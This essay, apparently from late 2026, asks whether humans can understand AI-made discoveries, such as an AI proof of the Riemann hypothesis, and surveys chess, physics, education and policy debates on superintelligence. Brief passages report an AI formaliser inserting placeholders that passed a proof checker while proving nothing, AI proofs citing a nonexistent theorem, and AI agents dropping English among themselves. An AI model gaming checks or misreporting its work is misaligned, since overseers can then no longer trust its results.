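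On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil hurriedly posted a rival proof, 940 pages of ordinary mathematical prose that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The argument turned out to rest on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. For a short time, mathematicians had Masullo's proof, which they could read, and the one Alpöge released, which they could trust. De Toffoli and Duede would say that neither was a solution.

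### Results that people could follow

Other AI results have been much easier to absorb. In July 2026 Alpöge announced that an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn the coordinates of one point into those of another by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place.

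With only one coordinate, this is easy to see, because the determinant is just the slope. A polynomial with the same non-zero slope everywhere is a straight line, which never takes the same value twice. (The polynomial *x*² sends 2 and −2 to the same value, but its slope changes and is zero at *x* = 0.) In higher dimensions, mathematicians had neither a proof nor a counterexample. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the new map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place.

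Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can check this without trusting Alpöge or his AI. But Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, wanted more than confirmation that the example was correct. People could confirm that, he said, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Buzzard says that to understand something is to make it "fit in your brain", so that you could produce the result again from the idea. A formula short enough to memorise can still fail that test if nobody can see how they would have come up with it. Tao had made sense of the counterexample by the end of the month.

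Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has a little under 2*n* such pairs (180 for 100 points). Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the number could never grow as fast as *n* to any fixed power greater than 1, such as *n*^1.01. Most mathematicians believed him for 80 years. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to describe arrangements in which the number does grow as fast as some such power, and mathematicians could then study those arrangements.

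Both of these results are disproofs, which may be why they were easier to take in, since a single counterexample refutes a general claim and people can look at it. By contrast, AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture true. The conjecture is roughly that if a low-degree polynomial always lies between 0 and 1 and varies a good deal, then at least one of its variables has a substantial influence on it. This limits how much faster quantum computers can be on typical inputs. The startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof in early November 2026, on the third day of a run of its research system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported that month that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

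The shortest of these papers, which Anthropic posted on 2 December, is five pages long, is signed by Claude, and settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves the points of a space around in a regular way, and the problem is whether it must send some smaller closed part of the space into itself. ("Closed" means roughly that the part includes its own edges.) In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates and at least two dimensions, every operator sends some line into itself. Claude constructed an operator on an infinite-dimensional space that sends no smaller closed part into itself except the trivial one containing only the zero point. A specialist could read the paper in a morning, but it is too early to say what mathematicians will learn from the construction.

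### Why some results were easier to digest

The most obvious difference between these results and the Riemann proof is length. Anybody could look at the Jacobian map, while the Riemann proof's 60,000 pages were too many for anyone to read before Christmas. A long proof takes more work to understand, but even a short one may not provide understanding. The Riemann proof was shortened by a factor of more than 200 in five days, and the part that people find hard to explain was still hard to explain afterwards. Mathew's complaint was about one of the shortest results of the year.

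New concepts would be a more serious obstacle, because people might not be able to learn them however long the explanation. So far there is little sign of them. Tao had said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, though he notes that he isn't a mathematician. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites via *Quanta*, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, the main difficulty for readers is breadth. They may know every ingredient by name and still be expert in only a few, which was Alpöge's position.

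This is encouraging for the teaching view, since people have already shown they can learn the ingredients. It isn't conclusive, because the estimate that nobody has explained could well contain a new idea. Pagel expects the code to contain new links between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, and says no one knows where they are. Alpöge suspects that the concepts are what is missing, and McBurnett quotes him blaming any real difficulty on a setup that is "just dumb at the moment".

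These cases don't show that people understand a result better when they helped to find it. Alpöge knew the field well enough to guide the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and did so for months, but his proof still arrived in a less intelligible form than results that needed far less human help. A human author may be more useful after the proof is found. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the proof to take some time to digest but noted that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge for help.

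Tao's post also includes a comparison that helps show how much exposition matters. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and his collaborators released two other results, both produced with heavy use of AI and both with Lean proofs. Tao ranked all three by how well digested they were. The first was a proof by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid can break down, which they had written up readably. The second was a proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. Its strategy was broadly clear and followed one of the routes experts had expected, which was to find an approximate solution numerically and then show that an exact one lies nearby, but the paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof, which had no paper, came last.

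The three proofs differed in how much work had gone into explaining them. The same mathematician was involved in all three, and each proof came with a Lean version, so neither the author's ability nor the certainty of the result explains the ranking. The Euler argument may have been easier to explain, but what happened over the following two weeks also suggests that the work of explaining matters. The theorem didn't change between 20 November and 2 December, but people went from having no account of the proof to having several, because they and their AI systems wrote them.

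This makes effort on exposition the most important of the four factors, and a proof's length determines how much of that effort it needs. AI may not be able to write good exposition as readily as it finds proofs. The thirteen unproved hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide suggest that it can't yet do so for the hardest part of this proof.

The Riemann hypothesis is also a very unusual case, because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Dozens of people set aside other work to check, shorten, map and explain the proof, and hundreds came to hear about it. Few of the 377 results from October are likely to get that much attention, and most of a superintelligence's theorems would probably be ones nobody had been waiting for.

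## How well AI explanations have worked so far

Dozens of people, often with help from AI, wrote the guides to the Riemann proof. A superintelligence would produce far more results than people could write up this way, so the teaching view depends on machines doing most of the explaining. Few researchers have tested whether people can learn from a machine that already surpasses them, and the most direct test was in chess.

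### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through the possible replies. In any position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others.

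The researchers assumed that some concept lay behind each choice, and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's internal activity. The network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. A direction is another list of the same length, *v*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the position a score for the concept, written *v* · *z*. The researchers looked for a *v* with few non-zero entries that met this condition at every step:

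*v* · *z* (chosen line) ≥ *v* · *z* (rejected line)

As an invented example with only three numbers, suppose the chosen move leads to (2, 5, 1) and the rejected move to (2, 1, 3). The direction (0, 1, 0) gives them scores of 5 and 1, so it might represent the reason for the choice. The real lists had up to 16,384 numbers, and each direction had to score the chosen line higher than several rejected ones. For plans to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers required the chosen line to score lower instead.

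This method produces many directions that represent ideas chess players already know or that apply to only one position. To find more advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this early version on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Finally, they kept only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

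The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no verbal explanation and no names for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
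|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted it) of 0.12, but those counts imply about 0.3 or more. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck, though it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

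A bigger weakness is that the computer pupil studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, but no grandmaster did. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or just to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four people.

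In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, which justifies the apparent waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

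*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, quotes the grandmaster explaining, in response to this line, that one of Black's good plans stops working once the pawn has moved, and that the pawn also gives White something to attack. This is understanding in the ordinary sense, because it includes why the move works and what would be different without it. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

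The grandmasters could explain particular moves and find some new ones, but neither they nor the researchers could say exactly what the concept was. Schut and colleagues describe it loosely as using an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, and say it isn't clear what its puzzles have in common. Chess coaches often teach by example in the same way, but this is slower than passing on knowledge through a written explanation, because each new player has to work through the examples.

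In their comments on the new puzzles, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. They had apparently learned to see the idea but trusted their old principles more. One player rejected a pawn advance because Black could hold on to an extra piece of material, but in AlphaZero's line Black's rook would end up badly placed. Schut and colleagues think this concept, which values space over material, may be inherently difficult or may need more examples.

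### Detectors that physicists only partly understand

The physicist Mario Krenn, whose group learned from the simplified designs of its program Theseus, has also tried to learn from much larger machine-made designs. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to design instruments for detecting gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as the collision of two black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms at right angles and measures tiny changes in their relative length.

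Ten optical parts can form more than 100 million arrangements, too many to examine one by one. Krenn and colleagues instead simulated a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, and made every part adjustable. A mirror set to let all the light through has no effect, so changing the settings can turn the same grid into very different detectors. Their algorithm, Urania, adjusted the settings to make the detector more sensitive, and other routines removed parts that made no difference.

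In about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO, in simulations. The researchers had first optimised Voyager's settings for each type of signal to make the comparison fair. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager, so it could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, within a volume of space about 69 times as large (4.1³).

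Krenn and colleagues then analysed several of the best designs, most of which used the same unusual layout. In LIGO, a beam splitter at the corner of the L divides one laser's light between the two arms. In the new layout, two lasers feed the arms separately, and light leaves the corner by two exits. If the lasers are exactly out of step, their light has opposite signs at the two exits, but the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror can then block one exit so that the laser light cancels and the signals add at the other. The best general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs a single 152-watt laser.

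A physicist who follows this explanation knows why the lasers must be out of step and what the extra mirror is for, and could use the layout in a new instrument. Many of the other techniques have no such explanation. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* says they are "still completely alien" to the researchers, who have published all 50 designs so that others can study them.

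In *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, Krenn says that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done". Urania provided no explanations of its designs. It made the physicists' work easier by removing unnecessary parts, but they had to find the ideas themselves. Every design used familiar parts and obeyed known physics, so the difficulty was in seeing how the parts worked together. People might not have that advantage with a superintelligence's discoveries.

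### Whether there is an idea to find

A successful design may not contain an idea that people can find, however hard they look. Some mathematical truths may have no explanation shorter than a brute-force check. Even when an explanatory idea exists, a machine can succeed without using it.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) found an example of this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a neural network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict where the planets would go next. Newton's law of gravitation explains all of these paths. The force between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and on the distance *r* between them:

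*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. To find out whether the network had learned something like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the forces themselves. A network that already used Newton's law should have done this well, but this one's predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. The formulas it found for the network's predicted forces looked nothing like Newton's law and were different for each sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but not for much else.

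So even a perfect method of reading this network would not have revealed the law of gravity. People looking for that law would do better to study the planets, as Kepler did, than the network that predicts their motion.

The network was small, though, and had learned only about orbits. A superintelligence would have good reason to look for laws, because one law can replace many rules of thumb and works in unfamiliar cases. The study shows that a system can predict accurately without having a compact idea, but it is weak evidence of how often a more capable system would have one.

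Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of AI models, have also become less hopeful about explaining everything they find there. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that it was moving away from that goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its working models on such tools. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main defence, and it now wants to concentrate on safety research that could produce benefits within 18 months.

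A translation that misses details can still be useful for monitoring if it reveals that a model is planning to deceive someone, but a scientist trying to learn a new theory of cancer needs the details to be right. If the scientist can't check the translation against anything else, they are relying on testimony again. Biologists studying the unfamiliar features of protein models are in a better position, because they can test an interpretation on real proteins.

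### What referees thought of AI proofs

If a model can write down its reasons clearly, people don't need to see inside it. The best evidence of how well models do this comes from First Proof, a project that a group of mathematicians set up to test AI on research problems. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published, so AI systems can't look up the answers. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some solutions from the first round were nearly impossible to check.

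*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, more formal round, in which four AI systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions. About 30 experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, the referees considered at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

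Referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones. Some solutions justified a crucial claim only by appeal to unspecified "standard arguments". One cited a paper for a theorem almost identical to the result it had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem.

Even correct solutions could be poor explanations. Two solutions to a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) earned the top rating. One followed the same strategy as the human proof, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", according to a referee. The other's technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line. None of the solutions to a geometry problem included a diagram, although mathematicians in that field need diagrams to follow such constructions. A solution to a topology problem used the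 word "admissible" throughout without defining it.

Other solutions were better written. The referees thought one solution, to a problem in computability theory, was perhaps slightly clearer than a typical human solution. Two of the topology solutions reminded them of how mathematicians write. So in mid-2026, AI systems could already explain some results well, but not reliably.

A fluent explanation can hide a mistake, as one incorrect solution to a problem about random processes shows. The solution correctly identified the key point of the argument, then cited a theorem to settle it. But the theorem guaranteed the required property only almost everywhere, and the argument needed it everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake. Such a reader could have followed every other step and felt sure they understood the proof, even though it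 was wrong.

The third round, in October 2026, tested newer systems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls on several commercial models, did best, solving nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself. The referees now scored exposition separately from correctness and found it "generally weak". About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition, although *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that four received full marks. ProofCouncil was therefore much more dependable at proving theorems than at explaining the proofs. The results don't show whether AI explanations were getting better, because the problems and the scoring had both changed since the second round.

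If AI systems learn to write more smoothly, their proofs may have the problem Tao described, of being so polished that readers can't see where the difficulty lies and find them "easy to read and hard to learn from". AI systems, especially commercial ones whose workings are secret, also reveal little about how they found a proof, so readers can't learn from the false starts.

Tao's evidence is mainly his own experience of struggling through Bourgain's papers, and other readers may have given up on them. A reader can also ask an AI to point out the hardest steps, but the steps that gave the AI trouble may not be the ones people find difficult. It would have to learn the difference from its readers, perhaps by watching where they get stuck, as good teachers do. The First Proof referees judged how well the solutions were written, but nobody measured what the referees had learned from them.

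### The feeling of understanding

Readers can't always judge how much they have learned. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett (2024) warn that AI could lead to science in which "we produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions that could keep scientists from noticing this. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do because an AI tool has modelled it accurately. They may think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. They may also treat the tool as objective, although its training data and design reflect particular points of view.

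The worry about depth draws on psychological research into everyday knowledge. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated how well they understood familiar devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain in writing how the devices worked. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who use AI could make the same mistake, but did not test this on scientists. Experiments with students and programmers offer more direct evidence.

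Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 secondary-school students practising mathematics in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints instead of answers and had guidance from teachers built in, and a third had only their usual notes and books. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127 per cent higher. When all the students then took an exam without AI, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as the latter.

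The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and their practice scores would not have revealed it either. This is close to the illusion that Messeri and Crockett describe.

The same thing can happen to professionals. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster at the tasks. Those who asked it to explain concepts did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code, but they had chosen how to use it, so they may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

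AI can also teach well. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught classes in a Harvard physics course of 194 students. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Its designers had instructed it to lead students through problems one step at a time rather than just give them the solution.

These studies suggest that how much students learn from an AI depends largely on whether they do the thinking themselves. Students learned little when the AI did the exercise for them and a lot when it made them do it. All three tested people soon after the lesson, so they didn't measure how long the effects last.

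These studies also have a limitation that matters more for superintelligence. The material was already well understood, and in Turkey and at Harvard, teachers helped prepare the AI's lessons. They knew which mistakes students usually make and which hints help. No human teacher could do this for a discovery that only a machine understood.

### Testing an explanation

The best way to find out whether an AI explanation works is to take the AI away and give people new problems. A practical version of the test could go like this:

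1. Choose an AI discovery that the participants don't know, and divide them at random into two groups.
2. Give one group the result with the AI's explanation. Give the other group only the result, and the same amount of time to study it.
3. Ask everyone to predict how well they will do.
4. Without AI, have them solve problems that neither the result nor the explanation covers. In some of these, change a condition so that anyone repeating a memorised answer will get it wrong.
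5. Ask them to explain the idea to somebody who hasn't seen it, and give that person some of the problems too.
6. Test both groups again several months later.

The comparison group would help separate what people learned from the explanation from what they could have worked out from the result alone. Participants' predictions would show whether they knew how much they had understood. Including a second learner would reveal cases like the AlphaZero concepts, where people seem to gain a skill they can't put into words.

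Such a test need not be very large. The grandmasters' success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need about 70 attempts at problems in each group, if every attempt were independent. They would need somewhat more if each person made several attempts, because those attempts wouldn't be fully independent. First Proof already brings experts together to read AI solutions, and could ask them to solve a related problem afterwards.

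By this standard, the AlphaZero study comes closest to success. The grandmasters solved unfamiliar puzzles without help, but the study had no comparison group and they were not asked to teach anyone else. The physicists would probably pass on the detector layout they explained, although they worked out that explanation themselves rather than getting it from Urania. They would probably fail on the techniques they still find alien.

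The test would be harder to run on a superintelligence's discoveries, because someone has to write the problems and mark the answers. In mathematics, a proof checker could do much of the marking, and in biology, an experiment could show whether a prediction was right. But if only the superintelligence could write good questions or recognise good answers, people would have to rely on it to judge how much they had understood.

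### Whether people will want to learn

A good explanation also needs a reader willing to spend years learning enough to follow it. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them replied before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, so that release can't explain their answers.

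These are the people who would have to understand the proofs of the next few decades and teach the students after them. If most of them left, mathematics could decline as the study of foliations did when students stayed away because they thought Thurston would solve everything first.

The survey is weaker evidence about motive than it might seem, because anxious people may have been more likely to reply, and people who say they are less likely to stay may still stay. The 70 per cent figure also combines people who have lost interest in mathematics with people who love it but expect fewer jobs. Universities could keep many of the people worried about jobs by paying them to explain AI results and by giving explanations the credit that Sanderson and Gowers want for them. Keeping people who no longer see the point of working out results that AI has already found would be much harder.

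## Whether the loss is a reason never to build superintelligence

If AI explanations don't work well enough, or too few people want to learn from them, the surest way to protect human science might be not to build superintelligence at all. The argument would go like this:

1. Human understanding of the world has great value.
2. If people build superintelligence, it will take over most of science.
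3. People will not understand most of what it discovers.
4. Its benefits will not make up for this loss.
5. No lesser measure would prevent the loss.
6. Therefore, people should never build superintelligence.

Three of the questions are factual: whether superintelligence would take over science, whether people could understand its results, and whether a lesser measure would work. The evidence on them so far comes from much weaker systems. How much people should value understanding is a question of value. The claim about benefits involves both kinds of question, because researchers might estimate how many lives a superintelligence would save, but no estimate can settle how many lives an understanding of biology is worth.

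The prediction that superintelligence would take over science depends on what institutions do as well as on what machines can do. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) compares the change to the industrial revolution. A university that can get in hours what a doctoral student produces in three years has a reason to buy computing time and admit fewer students. Computers go out of date in three to five years, so their owners want to use them as heavily as possible. Human science could therefore shrink without anyone deciding to end it.

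Some mathematics departments are already shrinking. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) notes that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year. Park attributes the cuts to both federal budget trouble and the idea that machines make mathematicians unnecessary, so they are weak evidence of what AI alone would do.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* considers it "highly plausible" that superintelligent investigators will use concepts beyond human comprehension, because AI systems have already designed computer chips that engineers can't understand. This is weak evidence, since a design can be hard to understand without containing any new concepts. Carter adds that AI systems may stop writing for human readers. Some AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI that appeared in January 2026,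 stopped using English with each other, though Carter considers Moltbook closer to slop than to science.

The sheer number of results is a better reason to expect that people would understand only a small share of them. But that share could include the ideas that explain most of the rest, in which case the loss would be smaller than the argument suggests.

Chirag Shah's *In defense of (human-led) science* (2026) describes a world with "papers but not understanding, discoveries but not discoverers". Shah thinks this world would be poorer in ways that no gain in efficiency could outweigh. But a permanent ban on superintelligence might prevent more than gains in efficiency, and the losses could include cures. Shah doesn't have to defend his claim as an argument for a ban, because he asks only for institutional commitment and different funding.

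### How far the critics go

It is hard to find anyone who argues that this loss is a reason never to build superintelligence, but the mathematician Max Weinreich goes further than most. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), he makes a case for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics and wants mathematicians to use their authority to oppose its development. He thinks people learn mathematics largely by working out and writing up their own proofs, so they lose understanding when a machine writes the papers.

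Weinreich also opposes AI because it could destroy mathematicians' jobs and because many people who build it think it could destroy the world. He finds it shocking that anyone would accept that risk for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could oppose superintelligence for these reasons without caring whether people understood its theorems. His practical proposals are for mathematicians and their institutions, and don't include a law against superintelligence.

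Three economists propose a temporary moratorium. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when AI gives people very good personal advice. People who solve their own problems also add to shared knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution on a public forum. If AI fixes the bug, the programmer has less reason to learn, and shared knowledge shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, the economists would suspend agentic AI until shared knowledge recovers, then permanently cap its accuracy.

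A permanent cap would presumably rule out a superintelligence that gave everyone the best advice it could. But Acemoglu and colleagues want the cap because shared knowledge leads to better decisions, not because understanding has intrinsic value. Their model also mainly covers AI that advises individuals. Knowledge is less likely to collapse if AI produces new insights of its own, as a superintelligence would, although they find that knowledge still erodes unless this effect is very strong.

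The number theorist Michael Harris published the essay *Knowledge Collapse* in the Boston Review in June 2026. He sees mathematics as a gift economy with no trade secrets, and thinks that understanding it depends on a culture people have built over centuries. He thinks that a commercial substitute for that culture would itself be a collapse of knowledge. He wrote that many of his colleagues imagined an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a nightmare a million lines long, and the actual AI proof, which came five months later, was 17 million lines long.

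Harris nevertheless ends his essay hopefully. He thinks mathematicians can still choose how to use AI, and he points to small projects that improve human understanding without creating a commercial product, including one that needed only a hundred-line program run on a laptop. He was in the working group that wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which does not propose a ban.

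The legal philosopher John Danaher takes the harm seriously but draws almost the opposite conclusion. His *Automation and Utopia* (2019) lists five ways automation threatens human flourishing: it makes the world more opaque, blocks achievement, captures people's attention, manipulates them and turns them into passive recipients of benefits.

In a talk on Digital Podcast (2019), Danaher compares people surrounded by AI to pigeons that the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed at random times in an experiment. The pigeons began to flap their wings and dance in circles, as if that brought the food. Danaher sees something similar in people who follow dubious advice about how to get a better score from a credit-scoring algorithm. He suggests that people should leave machines to do what they do best and do something else themselves. In his book he argues that people could flourish in virtual worlds, where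 achievement doesn't depend on being useful. So a person can consistently regard opacity as a serious harm and still welcome the technology that causes it.

### Contesting what nobody understands

People who doubt that understanding has much value in itself may still want to govern themselves. Heidari and Mohseni argue that people cannot contest or correct what they don't understand. Park puts it more strongly: "A system that nobody understands is a system that nobody can govern." If most science became impossible to contest and governments relied on it, voters would have little control over many of the decisions that shaped their lives.

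Heidari and Mohseni think people should decide which questions science pursues, even if a superintelligence knows what they want better than they do. They compare this to democracy, where a perfect forecast of who will win a vote can't replace holding it, because the winner's authority comes from the citizens who debated and voted.

This is a good reason for people to keep choosing the goals, but they can often do that without understanding the science. Voters can decide they want cleaner rivers, leave the chemistry to a machine, and then check whether the rivers are cleaner. It is harder to know whether the machine has described their choices fairly. Suppose a superintelligence tells a government that its only options are to build a dam or accept a drought. If nobody understood the water system, citizens could debate the two options for months without discovering that there was a cheaper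 third one.

Requiring a superintelligence to explain itself may not be enough. In his talk, Danaher describes an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen at Harvard, in which people used an algorithm's risk scores to make decisions about loans and pretrial release. Participants who received an explanation of the score stayed accurate only to the extent that they deferred more to the algorithm. Those who could see how past cases had turned out became overconfident and less accurate. Danaher warns against drawing too much from one study, and the participants were online workers with no special expertise. Still, the study suggests that people can receive an explanation without becoming any better at challenging the advice.

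Park proposes requiring AI systems to put the claims behind important advice into a form that a program can check. This would show whether the advice followed from its assumptions, but people would still have to judge the assumptions and make sure that the formal version was complete. When one team had an automated system formalise the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, the system filled gaps in the number theory with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing, and it takes someone who knows number theory to see what is missing.

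The argument from self-government is therefore a strong reason to keep human experts and to be careful about which decisions rest on unexplained results, but a weaker reason not to build superintelligence. A system that only answered questions about distant galaxies would do little harm to democracy, even if no one understood its answers. Voters could also decide, after a proper debate, to rely on a superintelligence for much more, but later generations might be unable to reverse that decision.

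### What a ban would leave in place

The argument for a ban also depends on an unstated assumption that people would keep their understanding if they didn't build superintelligence. AlphaFold is a narrow tool, yet biologists already rely on its predictions without being able to follow how it reaches them. If governments banned general superintelligence but allowed separate programs that designed drugs, proved theorems and forecast the climate far better than any person could, scientists might understand little more than they would with a superintelligence.

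Existing general systems can also cause this loss of understanding, as the Riemann proof shows. A ban that fully protected understanding would have to cover many systems short of superintelligence, and people would lose the benefits of those systems too.

A narrower ban, covering only general systems, could still help to keep people skilled at directing research, even if nobody understood how their tools worked. Crockett (2026), writing in *Daedalus*, worries about what people lose if they hand their own judgment to automated systems, and prefers tools for specific scientific tasks to "superintelligent" general ones. Someone using a narrow tool still has to direct the research, as the biologists who studied fertilisation did.

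People could also keep some of their understanding without a ban, by choosing to continue doing science themselves. Weinreich calls his version of this "natural mathematics", in which mathematicians could describe themselves as "AI vegetarian" or "AI vegan" and departments could reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI. After he circulated his essay, about 150 mathematicians wrote to him, which led to the founding of the Association for Human Mathematics. The association had about 700 members by late September 2026.

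Weinreich also suggests replacing authorship with "co-ownership" of ideas. Anyone would be entitled to co-own a paper, even after publication, if they could show that they understood it as well as its author should. The scheme would work for AI results too, since people could gradually become co-owners of a proof that no human wrote.

Voluntary science would be easiest to keep up in mathematics, which needs little besides time, paper and colleagues. A particle collider costs billions, and few governments would pay for one to rediscover what a superintelligence could tell them for free. Volunteers might also ignore the results that society relied on most. People who proved theorems for pleasure could preserve the skill of proof without understanding any new medicines. Their work might preserve much of the intrinsic value of understanding, especially if they still understood the most important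 ideas, but it would do very little for self-government.

### "Never" or "not yet"

If people could recover their understanding later, its loss would be a reason to delay superintelligence but a much weaker reason never to build it. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues helps to show when recovery is possible, because it includes a tipping point for shared knowledge. Old knowledge becomes less useful as the world changes, so people have to keep learning just to maintain the stock of useful knowledge, and they learn less when there is less shared knowledge to build on.

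In a simplified example with invented numbers, a community loses a tenth of its knowledge every year. If the stock is at least 60 units, people learn enough to add 10 units a year, and below 60 they stop learning:

| Stock now | Lost | Added | Stock a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 70 | 7 | 10 | 73 |
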